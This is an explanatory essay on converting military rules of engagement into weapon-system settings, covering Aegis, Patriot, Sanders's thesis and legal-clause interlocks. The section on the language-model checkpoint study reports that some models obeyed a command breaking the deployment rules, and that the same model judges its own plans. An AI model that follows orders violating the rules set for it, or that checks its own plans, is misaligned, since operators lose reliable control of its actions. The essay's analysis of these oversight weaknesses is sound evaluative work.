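# Translating rules of engagement into weapon system parameters and doctrine settings

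## What rules of engagement say and what a weapon system can be told

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority on when, where, against whom and how military forces may use force. They are written for people, such as a pilot, a sentry or the officer on watch in a warship. But some weapon systems carry out much of an engagement by themselves. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defense missile system, detect aircraft and missiles, label them, rank them by danger and, in some modes, fire unless a human intervenes. These systems act on settings rather than written orders. A setting is any value, zone, mode or stored rule that users or engineers can change to alter what the system does.

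Lawyers, planners, engineers and operators therefore share the work of turning the rules into settings. This work can produce a translation error, in which every component works as designed and the system follows its settings exactly, but the result is not what the rule's author intended. Governments keep most real ROE and settings secret, so public sources describe the general form of both well but give few actual numbers.

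### Law, policy and purpose

*Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for American military lawyers, gives the official US definition of the term as directives that "delineate the circumstances and limitations" under which US forces start or continue combat. This covers many kinds of rules. Martins (1994), an Army lawyer, gives three examples in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*: a bomber crew must confirm that all its targeting systems work before it attacks a Libyan barracks next to a populated area; Navy ships must stay out of a neutral country's waters; and a guard may use deadly force against saboteurs. A computer could check the bomber's equipment or the ship's position, but recognizing a saboteur is a different kind of task.

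*Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unclassified guide by drafters from four countries, describes law as the outer limit of any rule of engagement, with policy usually setting a tighter limit inside it. A government may accept less harm to civilians than the law of armed conflict would tolerate. It may forbid a particular weapon for fear of world opinion, or because using it could push an opponent into striking first and calling it self-defense. Military purpose can also restrict a rule. A unit on a training exercise abroad may have authority to fire only in self-defense, so that its activity stays limited to training. The finished rule often does not show which of these motives produced it. This makes encoding it difficult, because a legal limit will normally outlast the operation, while a political one may be gone in a week.

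The legal part of ROE is hard to specify. In armed conflict, ROE must respect distinction (attack only military targets), precautions in attack, and proportionality. The Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* warns that "proportionality" has two meanings. Under human rights law, it means comparing the response with the threat, while under the law of armed conflict it means comparing the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. An engineer given only the word could build either test. The rules that reach a weapon system's planners have already been translated once, from law into ROE. *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations*, which Carswell wrote as a Red Cross delegate to the US and Canadian forces, says that treaty and customary law do not translate easily into coherent guidance and ROE.

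ROE do not assign missions or give tactical instructions, as Cole and colleagues stress; operations orders do that. A rule may permit a ship to fire on an aircraft, but it will not normally specify how many missiles to fire or from which launcher. The system still needs both values, so they have to come from another source.

### Standing rules and what commanders add to them

The United States keeps one permanent set of rules and supplements it for each operation. The permanent set is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force*, dated 13 June 2005. It replaced the editions of 2000 and 1994, and the lawyers' handbook still treats it as current. Its core statement on self-defense is public. The enclosures on maritime, air, land and space operations are secret, so outsiders cannot check the parts closest to air defense.

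Commanders add supplemental measures for a given operation. Measures reserved to the President, the Secretary of Defense or the regional combatant commander generally permit a weapon or tactic that is otherwise off limits. Subordinate commanders can add only restrictive measures. According to *Rules of Engagement*, if no supplemental measures have been added, a commander may generally use any available weapon or tactic and reasonable force without asking first. A subordinate who tightens rules that the Secretary has approved must report it up the chain of command.

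Coalitions complicate this because two allies could own the same missile system and properly want different settings in it. NATO has its own ROE document, MC 0362/2, which its *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) lists among its references. The Sanremo text gives any country numbered series of options for drafting ROE, covering subjects such as target identification, zones and warnings. Its options often contradict one another on purpose, because national laws do. ROE are guidance in some countries and commands in others, and some countries do not regulate self-defense through ROE at all.

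### Three uses of the word "hostile"

Under the US rules, force is lawful on the basis of either conduct or status. Conduct means a hostile act or hostile intent, either of which permits self-defense. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or other designated persons or property, including force used directly to impede US forces in their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of the same targets. The judgment that force is imminent rests on "all facts and circumstances known to U.S. forces at the time", and anyone at any level may make it. Imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and the definition gives no threshold for distance, speed or time.

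Status-based rules depend on which force a target belongs to, rather than on what it is doing. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, US units may attack its members on sight unless they are surrendering or out of the fight through wounds or sickness. A sensor can partly determine what a target is doing from its position, speed and heading, but identifying its force requires other evidence, such as a transponder reply, an electronic emission, a flight plan or a visual sighting by a person.

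An air defense system keeps a track for each object it detects. The track is a running record of the object's position, speed, heading and identity, and one possible identity is "hostile". That label may reflect the object's conduct, its status or just a score that passed a threshold, so a lawyer and a console operator can both use the word correctly and mean different things.

ROE often also require positive identification before anyone fires. US forces have commonly defined this as reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. The person with the weapon decides how much certainty is reasonable, but in an automated system, whoever chose the threshold decides.

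Rules of engagement (ROE) that work badly can make people too slow to fire or too quick. Martins gives an example of each. In Beirut in 1983, marine sentries with contradictory ROE reacted hesitantly to a truck bomb, and the attack killed 241 marines and sailors. In Somalia ten years later, a soldier killed an unarmed civilian who was running away, and later claimed to have been firing a permitted warning shot. Martins concludes that ROE have most of their effect before the shooting starts, because people under fire fall back on their training. This is almost literally true of an automated system, whose conduct in a fight follows from what people entered earlier, apart from what an operator can still change in the last seconds.

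### Free, tight and hold

Air defenders already use an order that resembles a setting, the weapons control status. Its three values set how certain units must be of a target's identity before they fire. Under weapons free, they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, they may fire only at what they have positively identified as hostile under the rules in force. Under weapons hold, they may fire only in self-defense or on a formal order.

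In practice, free and tight differ in how they treat unidentified aircraft. An aircraft that does not answer and is on no known flight plan is a permitted target under free but not under tight.

Weapons control status is probably the easiest part of ROE to put into a machine, since it is a three-position switch acting on a label the system already holds. Assigning and interpreting that label is harder. In the 1980s a Patriot battery sorted its tracks into friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile, so someone had to decide whether an assumed friend counted as "not friendly". The status order does not specify that, or how much evidence should move a track from unknown to hostile. Planners have to write these rules down separately, and the U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defense lists an "ROE/identification matrix" among the things they must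 produce before an operation.

### One track, from detection to firing

The Army divides an engagement into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, engage, and assess. The other services use different words for much the same actions. Suppose an aircraft crosses a border and flies toward an air base that a Patriot battery defends.

Someone chooses the sector a radar will cover before any object appears on the screen. No rule of engagement dictates that choice, but it determines which objects the rules can apply to. The Patriot radar in the Army's manual covers a sector rather than a full circle, and the battalion normally sets the left and right limits of each battery's sector of fire. If an aircraft comes in from outside the sector, the battery may have no track of its own.

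Detection means only that a sensor, such as a radar, has picked up something of possible military interest. The system does not yet have grounds to treat it as an aircraft, a flock of birds or a false return.

Next the system combines successive positions into a track and begins identification, which tries to determine whether the object is friendly or hostile. Identification includes classification, which establishes the object's type, such as cruise missile or manned aircraft, and discrimination, which separates real objects from decoys. The system or an operator may send an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The ROE depend mostly on this stage, and a mistake here affects later stages. If the software classifies a manned aircraft as a missile, every later setting meant for missiles applies to it.

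Threat evaluation then estimates what the object is heading for, where it would strike and when it would arrive. These results help determine which tracks take priority. They depend on a list of defended assets. Commanders nominate assets for the list, staffs weigh how critical, vulnerable and threatened each one is, and the joint force commander decides their order and what the available forces will cover. For ballistic missile defense, each asset gets a level of protection from 0, meaning accept the risk, to 4, meaning nearly leak-proof. How urgent an aircraft appears therefore depends partly on a judgment, perhaps weeks old, about what is worth protecting.

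Threat evaluation does not measure hostile intent. A predicted path that ends at the air base shows only where the aircraft would go if it kept flying the same way. An airliner approaching a civilian runway next door could produce much the same prediction.

Weapons assignment pairs the target with a unit, a launcher and a missile, along with a method of fire. In shoot-look-shoot, the crew or the system fires once, checks the result, and fires again if there is time. A salvo sends two missiles almost together from different launchers, and a ripple spaces them at set intervals. Planners choose among these methods to meet a design goal, such as the Army's example of letting less than 10 percent of attackers through. Most of this is tactics, and the ROE matter mainly because of debris, stray missiles, and the general limit that force in self-defense should not exceed what a decisive response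 requires.

Engagement is the decision to fire. In the joint definition that the Army uses, "engage" is an order that may either direct an attack or authorize one. A designated commander holds the authority to engage within a "kill chain," the manual's term for a linked series of commanders who can approve an engagement. The Army wants that authority delegated as far down as possible because time is short. Depending on the mode, the last step is a person pressing a button or choosing not to stop the system.

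The final step is to assess whether the shot worked and whether to fire again. If the aircraft has turned away in the meantime, the facts behind the original permission may have changed, but a setting that calls for a second missile against any surviving target would not account for this.

The rules of engagement bear directly on two of these steps, identification and the decision to fire. Planners set the radar sectors, asset lists and firing methods as part of the defense design, often with other concerns in mind. But those choices help determine whether the rule takes effect as its author intended, so translation errors in them are easy to miss.

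### Who can reach which setting

Settings differ in who can change them and how quickly. Most fall into one of four layers, though the boundaries vary by system and the times below are rough.

| Layer | Who can change it | Typical speed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants fixed in software | The manufacturer and the service's engineers | Months or years | How radar returns become a track; the logic that tells a missile from an aircraft |
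| Data loaded for a theater | Planning staffs and technical specialists | Hours to weeks | Defended assets, air corridors, IFF codes, identification criteria |
| Statements written by the unit | The ship's or battery's own officers | Minutes to hours | If-then rules for tracks with a given label in a given zone |
| Switches at the console | The operator on watch | Seconds | Weapons control status, manual or automatic mode, an order to hold fire on one track |

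An operator may be able to reach a setting without having the authority to change it. For example, the operator may enter the weapons control status with one hand movement, but a higher commander gives the order for it.

The layers also depend on one another. Suppose a ship's officers write a short, easily checked statement that applies to hostile tracks inside a certain zone. The zone comes from theater data, and whether a track counts as hostile depends on identification criteria that other people chose and software that others wrote years before, so the officers can read their own statement correctly and still be wrong about what it will do.

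Political guidance can change overnight, but only the layers that can be updated that quickly will reflect the change. If the new rule depends on a distinction the software does not make, such as between two kinds of aircraft that it puts in a single class, no setting can express it, and the crew has to apply it themselves. The Army notes that its planning software is specific to each system, so a task force with several systems has to do part of its combined defense design by hand. Planners may then enter the same rule differently in two systems.

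### Permission and trigger

Rules of engagement (ROE) mostly permit actions rather than require them. An officer who is permitted to fire can still wait, radio again, or decide that something about the situation seems wrong. A setting, however, triggers or blocks an action whenever its conditions are met, so anyone translating a permission into a setting has to make a choice that the rule's author left open. The system could alert the operator, recommend an engagement, or fire, and all three are consistent with a rule that permits firing.

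Rules of engagement and weapon settings also differ in what an omission means. Under the US standing rules, a commander with no supplemental restriction is generally free to act. When a setting is blank, the system follows a default that its programmers chose and that the rule's author may not know exists. That default could be to fire, to ignore the track or to wait for a human.

Unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or hostile intent. No supplemental measure can take that away, though a commander may limit how individual members of the unit defend themselves. The U.S. Air Force describes the right of self-defense as inherent in all ROE and weapon control procedures, so it still applies under weapons hold, in an excluded sector, and against a track mislabelled as a friend.

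Under the right of self-defense, the captain of a US destroyer may defend the destroyer and other US forces nearby without asking permission. To defend an allied frigate alongside from an incoming missile, the captain needs an authorization of collective self-defense, which only the President or the Secretary of Defense can give. The entries for the two ships on a list of defended assets can be identical.

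The right to fire in self-defense also does not guarantee that a crew can fire. If the settings have screened out a track, the crew must notice it and override the label or block before engaging. The captain keeps the legal authority to fire throughout, but whether enough time remains to use it depends on the missile's speed and the number of steps the console requires.

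## Turning a written rule into conditions a machine can test

In this invented example, a warship is passing through a strait beside an airliner route. One rule allows the ship, after giving a warning, to engage an aircraft that closes on it and shows hostile intent. An officer can apply that rule as written, but a combat system can test only the data it has, such as range, heading, altitude and transponder replies. Someone therefore has to choose a measurable substitute for each phrase in the rule.

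| Phrase in the rule | Measurable stand-in | What the stand-in misses | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an aircraft" | Speed and altitude typical of manned aircraft | Drones and slow missiles can fly at the same speeds and heights | Machine, with some errors |
| "closes on it" | Range falling; predicted closest approach under 3 nautical miles | Airliners also get nearer before they pass; an attacker can launch a missile from far away | Machine |
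| "shows hostile intent" | No IFF reply; off the airliner route; losing altitude; took off from a military airfield; emissions from a radar that aims weapons | Broken transponders, detours around storms, airfields that civilians share; an attacker who flies like an airliner with the radar off | Person, using signs the machine collects |
| "after a warning" | Radio warning sent, then 30 seconds without a turn | Whether the pilot heard it, understood it and knew who it was for | Machine keeps the log; person judges the response |
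| "may" | Alert the officer, recommend firing, or fire | Reasons to wait that nobody listed in advance | Person |
| Proportionality (unstated, but it still applies) | Predicted debris area; distance to other traffic | Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain | Person |

If "closes on it" is encoded as falling range, the test will catch every airliner approaching on a route that passes near the ship. Suppose the ship is stationary and θ is the angle between the aircraft's heading and a straight line to the ship. At range R and speed v, the range falls at v cos θ, and an aircraft that holds its heading will pass the ship at a distance of R sin θ. For an airliner flying at 450 knots on a route that passes 6 nautical miles from the ship, θ is about 8.6 degrees at 40 miles out, and the range is falling at 445 knots. At 20 miles, the range is still falling at 429 knots.

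Closest approach is a better test, because the airliner would pass 6 miles from the ship, outside the 3-mile limit. But the test needs an accurate heading. An error of 5 degrees toward the ship, which is possible with a new track or a turning aircraft, reduces the passing distance predicted from 40 miles out to about 2.5 miles. Waiting for a better measurement leaves less time to respond, and at 450 knots an aircraft covers the last 20 miles in 2 minutes 40 seconds.

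Sensors can't measure intent, and each sign in the table has innocent explanations. A pilot who means harm can also avoid showing most of the signs. Several signs together are better evidence than one, but that doesn't settle how much evidence should make a track hostile. Under the US definition, hostile intent also depends on all the facts known at the time, many of which are not in any track. For example, a neighboring state may have announced an exercise that morning, or a similar aircraft may have flown the same approach the day before and turned away. An officer can consider such a fact as soon as it arrives, but the system needs someone to have built a way to enter it.

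The warning clause is a problem of logic. "Engage only if warned" makes the warning necessary, while "engage if warned" makes it sufficient. A programmer who wrote the second would have turned a radio call into a license to fire. Even the correct version has a gap. If the aircraft fires first, the condition "warned" is false and the coded rule blocks the ship from shooting back, although no rule of engagement can take away the right of self-defense. The written rule does not mention this exception because its readers already know it. The coded rule has to include it:

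may engage = (closing AND hostile intent AND warned) OR hostile act

An imminent attack that leaves no time for a warning also has to be defined in conditions a machine can test, and someone has to decide how many seconds count as "no time."

### Sanders's automated unit

*Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* (Sanders, 2009) attempted this for a whole set of rules. In this master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Sanders, a US Navy officer, designed a "rules of engagement unit" for defense against ballistic missiles. Because there is so little time to respond, the only part humans have in the decision is to override it.

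The unit's rule base holds the rules in if-then form. Its domain knowledge is a structured description of the sensors, weapons and commanders and how they relate, down to individual submarines listed by class. An inference engine compares incoming data with both. It can work forward from the data to the conclusions that follow, or backward from a goal such as "shoot" to the facts that would have to be true. When an infrared sensor detects a launch, an interface panel passes the data to the unit. The engine looks up what the object is and which rules apply, and the unit returns "Shoot," "Don't Shoot" or "Wait." The battle manager, the software that runs the engagement, then acts on the answer.

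The domain knowledge can change the result as much as the rules can. In a walk-through that Sanders offered only as a sample in the thesis, the engine goes from a detected threat to a ballistic missile submarine, then looks for a missile with the range to reach the threat country. Those steps suit retaliation, but the unit is supposed to be choosing an interceptor. Most of the policies contain only the verb "shoot," with no weapon or target, so an engine following them could not distinguish interception from retaliation. Someone reading only the rules would not find this error.

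Sanders proposed entering rules into the unit through the policy workbench, a set of software tools that Sibley, Michael and Wexelblat described in the early 1990s for people who write policy but not code. One tool translates statements in near-ordinary English into a common format, another stores them, and a third checks the collection for consistency and completeness. Sanders called the workbench the logical choice for automated ROE, but based the unit on a different architecture and did not run any policies through either.

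The thesis proposes ten sample policies, each beginning "Shoot if," but does not state how they combine. The table below covers both obvious readings: any one policy is enough to authorize fire, or all ten must hold.

| Shoot if... | What the system could fire at if this were enough | What it could not fire at if this were required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Three sources supply intercept data, or two do and an authorized operator overrides the shortfall | An airliner on three radars | A missile that only one sensor can see |
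| 2. Coordinates, time, speed and weapon type are known for a moving threat | A friendly missile with the wrong label | A missile of unknown type |
| 3. The engagement falls inside a preset window | Anything flying through the window | A missile just outside it |
| 4. The window is a set distance, such as 300 miles, from foreign territory other than the enemy's | Anything over open ocean | A missile near a neutral border |
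| 5. Someone or something has validated the tracking data | Any well-tracked aircraft | Any missile while the validation link is down |
| 6. The database is no more than ten days old | Anything, after an update | Anything, on day eleven |
| 7. The chance of a successful intercept is at least 80 percent | Any easy target | A missile when the only available shot has a 70 percent chance |
| 8. The weapon behaves as the database describes | Any familiar missile, including a friendly one | A new or modified missile |
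| 9. The system has identified a threat | Whatever it has mistaken for a threat | A missile it has not yet identified |
| 10. Higher leadership has not overridden the system | Anything, while headquarters is silent | Only what headquarters has ruled out |

Sanders's thesis does not make clear whether any one of the ten policies is enough to authorize fire or all ten must hold. The difference matters because the first reading would authorize fire at an airliner whenever there was a good chance of a hit, and under the second an out-of-date database would prevent a country from defending itself. Sanders calls the policies constraints, which suggests that all ten must hold. But the thesis also gives three sample rules in the form the engine would use, and these attach single conditions to actions. Intercept data from three sources lead to "Shoot," as do complete tracking data, while two sources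 without an override lead to "Don't Shoot." A missile with complete tracking data from only two sources, and no override, therefore produces both answers. None of the policies leads to "Wait."

Requiring all ten conditions can keep the defense from firing when it should, even if each condition is reasonable. If each holds 95 percent of the time in cases where the defense ought to fire, and they fail independently, all ten hold in only about 60 percent of those cases. Policy 2 also conflicts with a scenario in the thesis, in which sensors detect a missile but cannot identify it. If the weapon type is a requirement, the system can never fire at that missile, however well it is tracking it.

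The ten conditions serve different purposes, which a single list obscures. Identifying a threat gives a reason to fire, while the engagement window and the override from headquarters limit firing. The 80 percent figure is mostly tactical, useful for deciding when to shoot or which interceptor to use. The age of the database is a maintenance matter, so a late update should trigger an alarm but should not determine whether a city is defended.

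Sanders's thesis draws on a 2005 dissertation by Dale Scott Caffall that also mixes ROE with tactics. The dissertation's "ROE data store" holds the shot doctrine, the trigger for firing and the number of interceptors to keep in reserve. Most of these are tactics, which belong in operations orders rather than ROE.

Sanders did not build or test the unit. The thesis lists finding conflicts as one of the unit's main functions but leaves resolving them to future work. Sanders also asks whether the technology to resolve them exists.

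### Permissions, defaults and exceptions

Sanders borrowed the format of the rules from a general model of automated policy, in which each rule has a condition and an action. That format has no obvious way to express "may." One way to keep the officer free to wait in the strait is to make the action "tell the officer that firing is permitted" instead of "engage." The officer then has to read the message and decide, which takes some of the 2 minutes 40 seconds.

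The format also doesn't specify what happens when no rule applies or when two rules conflict. Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *REGARD*, addressed both cases for automated defense of computer networks rather than for weapons. When a security program proposes an action, such as deleting a file, their system checks it against rules written by human experts, who sort actions into those the program may take alone, those that need a person's confirmation and those it must never take. The system refuses any action that no rule matches, and applies the most restrictive rule when several match. The team demonstrated the system with two rules for a web system and two for a network.

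If the stricter rule wins every conflict, a permission meant as an exception to a prohibition can never take effect. In one of their examples, one rule forbids deleting anything in a folder of users, and a second, presumably meant as an exception, allows deletion in the administrator's subfolder. The system still refuses a request to delete the subfolder.

A refused deletion rarely hurts anyone, but refusing by default and always applying the stricter rule would both be dangerous for a warship. If the system refuses by default, it won't respond to a kind of attack nobody listed. If the stricter rule always takes precedence, a no-fire zone around the airliner route cancels self-defense inside the zone. By contrast, the default in the US standing rules is freedom to act.

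Legislation handles this by layering exceptions over general rules, and programmers have known how to code such layers for decades. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point to a 1986 program by Sergot and Kowalski that expressed the British Nationality Act 1981 in logic. The strait rule could take the same form, with each line overriding the ones above it:

1. Do not engage.
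2. The officer may engage an aircraft that is closing, shows hostile intent and has received a warning.
3. Do not engage while a hold order from a higher commander is in force.
4. The officer may engage in self-defense against a hostile act, or against an imminent attack that leaves no time for a warning.

The order of the lines affects what the rules mean, because later lines override earlier ones. If a programmer swapped lines 3 and 4, a hold order would cancel the right of self-defense, although the wording would be the same. A lawyer who checked the wording of each line but did not know that order matters would approve both versions.

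### A language model as the rule checker

Language models can avoid the work of rewriting rules in layers because they can take the rules in plain English. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for a simulated military checkpoint with four gates guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots.

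The checkpoint has thirty rules: ten labeled as ROE, ten on workflow and ten on what each device can do. Each rule has a priority of critical, high or medium. The rules cover points Sanders left open. One makes defensive monitoring the default when intent is ambiguous, and another bars operators from overriding safety or the ROE.

An operator types a command, such as to send a drone to the north gate. A retrieval program scores all thirty rules for similarity to the command and picks the top three. The system puts these into a prompt with the position and status of each device, and a language model returns a plan that lists devices and instructions. A second model, the judge, checks the plan against the rules before the devices carry it out. Afterward, the judge checks the devices' reported positions to see whether the plan worked.

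The team ran ten commands through four small open models on an ordinary desktop computer without a graphics processor. They scored the results by the judge's verdict, which could allow for context and intent, and by a strict test that failed a mission if any required action was missing or any rule was broken. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, passed all ten commands on both measures and took an average of 4.17 seconds from command to confirmed completion. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 80 percent with the judge and 70 percent on the strict test. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst, failing every mission that involved several events at once and the unknown-vehicle and policy tests, even by the judge's standard.

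These results are weak evidence that the method would be safe with weapons. Only one of the ten commands was an order to break the rules: "Send all assets to the east gate immediately." Some models obeyed it and left other gates empty. The strict test counted that as a failure, but it could still pass under the judge's standard. The judge is the same underlying model with a different prompt, so if the model misreads a rule while planning, it may well misread it again while judging.

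All four models are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what a current model would do. A better model would not fix the retrieval step, which selects the rules the model receives. Part of the retrieval score is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. By a plain word count, the order to send everything to the east gate shares three of sixteen words with the rule that keeps one asset at each gate, but none with the critical rule that operators cannot override safety or the ROE. The rest of the score compares the texts as strings of characters, and the rules' priority labels do not affect the score.

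The team's own example has this problem. When an unknown vehicle approaches the west gate, the retrieval program picks an inspection procedure, a rule about verifying identity and a rule about restricted zones, but not the critical rule against lethal force without confirmed hostile intent. The omission probably does no harm at this checkpoint, because the rules limit the devices to observing, blocking and issuing warnings. If a device were armed, the model would be planning its actions without the most important rule.

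The paper also contains a small translation error. In the full list, rule ROE-07 forbids entry into restricted zones unless a verified threat is present. In the simplified sample prompt, ROE-07 reads "Protect restricted zone access points." This changes a prohibition on entering into a duty to protect, so a model given the simplified version could send a robot into a zone that the full rule forbids it to enter.

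Rules written in plain English can still conflict. One workflow rule keeps at least one asset at each gate at all times. Another allows the system to redeploy every asset if a confirmed threat requires it. Both are labeled high priority, so the labels do not determine which rule the system should follow when such a threat appears.

### Orders as executable legal clauses

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed turning the ROE, the commander's intent and the mission plan into legal instruments that software can execute. While drafting the order in its usual format, a planner would pair a paragraph with a coded clause that states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. An officer's approval would put the plan into force and record who set its limits.

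A "legal interlock," which can be software or a chip inside the vehicle, then checks each act before it happens. It can allow the act, deny it, forward the question to another control system with authority to decide, or escalate it to a named person when the clauses cannot resolve the case. Machine learning in this design can deny an act, escalate it or require another approval, but it cannot turn a denial into permission. In the checkpoint system, by contrast, a language model both writes the plan and approves it.

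For some kinds of engagement, the designers would require separate approvals from several officers, such as a commander and a legal officer, before a system could use force. Each allied system could carry its own country's restrictions, and all of them could check the same version of a shared set of terms. A drone that loses contact would keep the clauses it had at launch, and its authority would end at the limits of area, time and target type that the commander had set.

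Escalation works only if someone has time to answer. Suppose the ship in the strait sends its warning when the aircraft is 20 miles away and then waits 30 seconds. By then the aircraft is about 16 miles away and will reach the ship in 2 minutes 10 seconds. That may be enough time for one officer to consider one aircraft. With six aircraft, the officer has about 20 seconds for each, and less in practice because a defensive missile also needs time to fly. The plan therefore has to set a default for when no answer comes.

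Nobody has published a test of this design with military rules. The main worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They are running simulations that compare AI agents with and without the system, but have not reported the results. They also acknowledge that their statements about preventing particular failures are claims about the design, which still need a formal specification and an explicit account of the threats the system must withstand.

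### Whether legal standards can be encoded

Some researchers doubt that code can capture the most important parts of the law. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) surveys attempts to build ethical limits into machines, including Ronald Arkin's 2008 architecture for robots that would obey the laws of war and their ROE. Arkin's "ethical governor" was meant to prevent a robot from performing impermissible acts, but the architecture did not specify how to determine whether an act was permissible. Nallur concludes that no known governor could make the inference needed to judge proportionality, and that distinguishing military from non-military targets is also fundamentally hard to turn into constraints.

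Designers also cannot foresee every situation, so a system that depends on rules written in advance will struggle with cases nobody imagined. Even foreseen cases can cause trouble. According to Nallur, a team that built a governor on formal logic in 2006 found that simple contradictions between rules and situations made it hard to guarantee the system's behavior.

Since 2020, language models have become able to write a fluent assessment of proportionality for almost any case, including one their designers never imagined. The assessment can still be wrong, and the ability to produce it does not settle who is responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues, writing when such models were available, still leave judgments of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. Their design allows software to inform those judgments but not to make them.

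The usual reply to the objection is that nobody needs to encode the whole law. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, lists the kinds of ROE that could become programmed limits: a geographical zone, a list of permitted tasks, time checks, advance permission or refusal for particular targets, and a requirement to flag anything unexpected. People would still make the value judgments. Blycha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They accept that only prescriptive rules, such as tax calculations, translate readily into code. In their method, the written text keeps its full legal meaning, and the code beside it covers only the conduct the system must require or prevent.

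Nallur notes that if a system can satisfy a constraint of this kind, it is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state, and that the system can report which constraint stopped it. But this certainty covers only the state as the system represents it. A ban on firing into the airliner route protects an airliner only if the system has located both the route and the aircraft correctly.

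Vestner is more optimistic about choosing which rules apply in a given situation. He regards this as a fairly uncomplicated rational process that AI might take over. The checkpoint experiment is a reason for caution, because its retrieval step left out the critical rule on lethal force when an unknown vehicle approached, even though there were only thirty rules.

The reply works well for rules that restrict force. In the strait, engineers could encode a no-fire zone, a logged warning and a hold order without a theory of intent, and each would make a wrong shot less likely. But none of these is a reason to fire. Under the invented rule, that reason is hostile intent, which the narrow approach leaves to a person to judge.

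A system that fires unless someone stops it also needs a reason to fire, and a commander can supply one only by deciding beforehand that any track with certain features will count as hostile. Most officers could comfortably make that decision about a supersonic missile skimming the sea toward the ship, because no airliner flies like that. The decision is harder for an aircraft flying at 450 knots at the edge of an airliner route, because the commander would be judging the pilot's intent in advance, possibly before the pilot has taken off.

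## Setting how much evidence makes a track hostile

A commander who decides in advance which tracks will count as hostile has to specify what evidence to use and how much of it is enough. The Army calls the types of evidence identification criteria, which are facts that a sensor or an observer can report, such as a transponder reply or a position inside a flight corridor. The amount of evidence required is a threshold, and it determines how many friendly aircraft the system will label hostile to catch a given share of the enemy's. Phrases such as "reasonable certainty" do not specify a number for that threshold.

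### The available evidence

IFF is the usual starting point, but it can identify only friends, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, a neutral, or a friend whose transponder has failed. The query and the reply need encryption, or an enemy could learn to send the right answer. The codes have to change often, and every unit has to receive the new ones. NATO's current airspace control doctrine makes Mode 5, the newer encrypted form of IFF, a standard for entering a theater of operations.

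Flight corridors provide a different kind of evidence, because a pilot who flies the right route at the right height probably knows the plan, and friendly pilots are more likely to know it. Under the U.S. Army's *Airspace Control* (2013), the area air defense commander identifies the corridors and zones that the defense needs, and the airspace control authority approves or amends requests for airspace. The joint force commander normally gives both jobs to one officer. Airliners and relief flights use the same airspace, so a corridor that ignores them will make innocent aircraft look like violators.

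The point of origin helps if a radar detected the aircraft taking off or crossing a border. Speed and altitude can distinguish a missile from an airliner, but they rarely distinguish one side's fighters from the other's. Radar-based type recognition tries to tell fighters apart by picking out features of a particular aircraft. It works best when the two sides fly different types. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Office of Technology Assessment noted, Iraq flew some of the same French-made aircraft as the French, who were fighting against it.

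The usefulness of each criterion depends on what the unit is defending. The crew of an aircraft carrier assumes that an ambiguous aircraft may be hostile until something proves it friendly, so the crew mostly needs a reliable way to recognize friends. An interceptor pilot covering a wide area starts from the opposite assumption and needs positive evidence of an enemy. A missing IFF reply could justify a shot from the carrier but mean very little to the interceptor pilot. Copying criteria from one unit to the other would therefore change the rule's effect, even if its wording stayed the same.

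### How Patriot adds up the evidence

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) gives an unusually full public account of track identification in a real system. Patriot's software has changed since, but the manual shows which parts of the decision the Army gave to engineers, which to planners and which to the crew.

In manual mode, every track starts as unknown and an operator assigns its identity. In automatic mode, which the Army preferred as faster and more consistent, the software scores each track every few seconds. A track gains points for fitting a friendly criterion and loses them for fitting a hostile one. Enough positive points make it an assumed friend or a friend, enough negative points make it hostile, and anything in between is unknown.

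The criteria are mostly geographical. The software checks whether the track began in a friendly or hostile area, whether it has entered a prohibited or restricted zone, and whether it is using a safe passage corridor. It also checks speed, IFF replies, jamming, and "pop-up," the sudden appearance of a track that the radar had not been following. The unit draws the zones before the battle and decides whether jamming and pop-up may count as hostile signs.

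Neither the unit nor the crew can change how many points each criterion carries. They can only choose among three complete sets of values, one for peacetime, one for a transition or heightened alert, and one for wartime. The values are in a classified manual. A unit still strongly influences the result, because it decides where the zones go. If it drew a restricted zone across an airliner route, every airliner on that route would lose points.

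A label from an operator or a higher headquarters replaces the software's label, with two exceptions. First, a valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted IFF of the time, makes the track a "true friend" in either mode, though an operator can revoke that label by hand. Second, when an operator at a battery labels a track unknown, the software clears the old label and scores the track again. An operator who doubted a hostile label and pressed "unknown" to be safe could therefore see the track turn hostile again a few seconds later.

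The manual also warns crews that the software may label a track hostile or unknown even though it answers in Mode 3, an unencrypted mode that airliners use too. An officer may have to relabel such a track as a friend. An airliner's safety could therefore depend on someone noticing the reply in time.

The system then combines the label with the weapons control status. Under hold, it engages nothing automatically, and it defaults to tight if nobody selects a status. Patriot gives assumed friends the same protection as friends, though the status order does not specify whether to do so.

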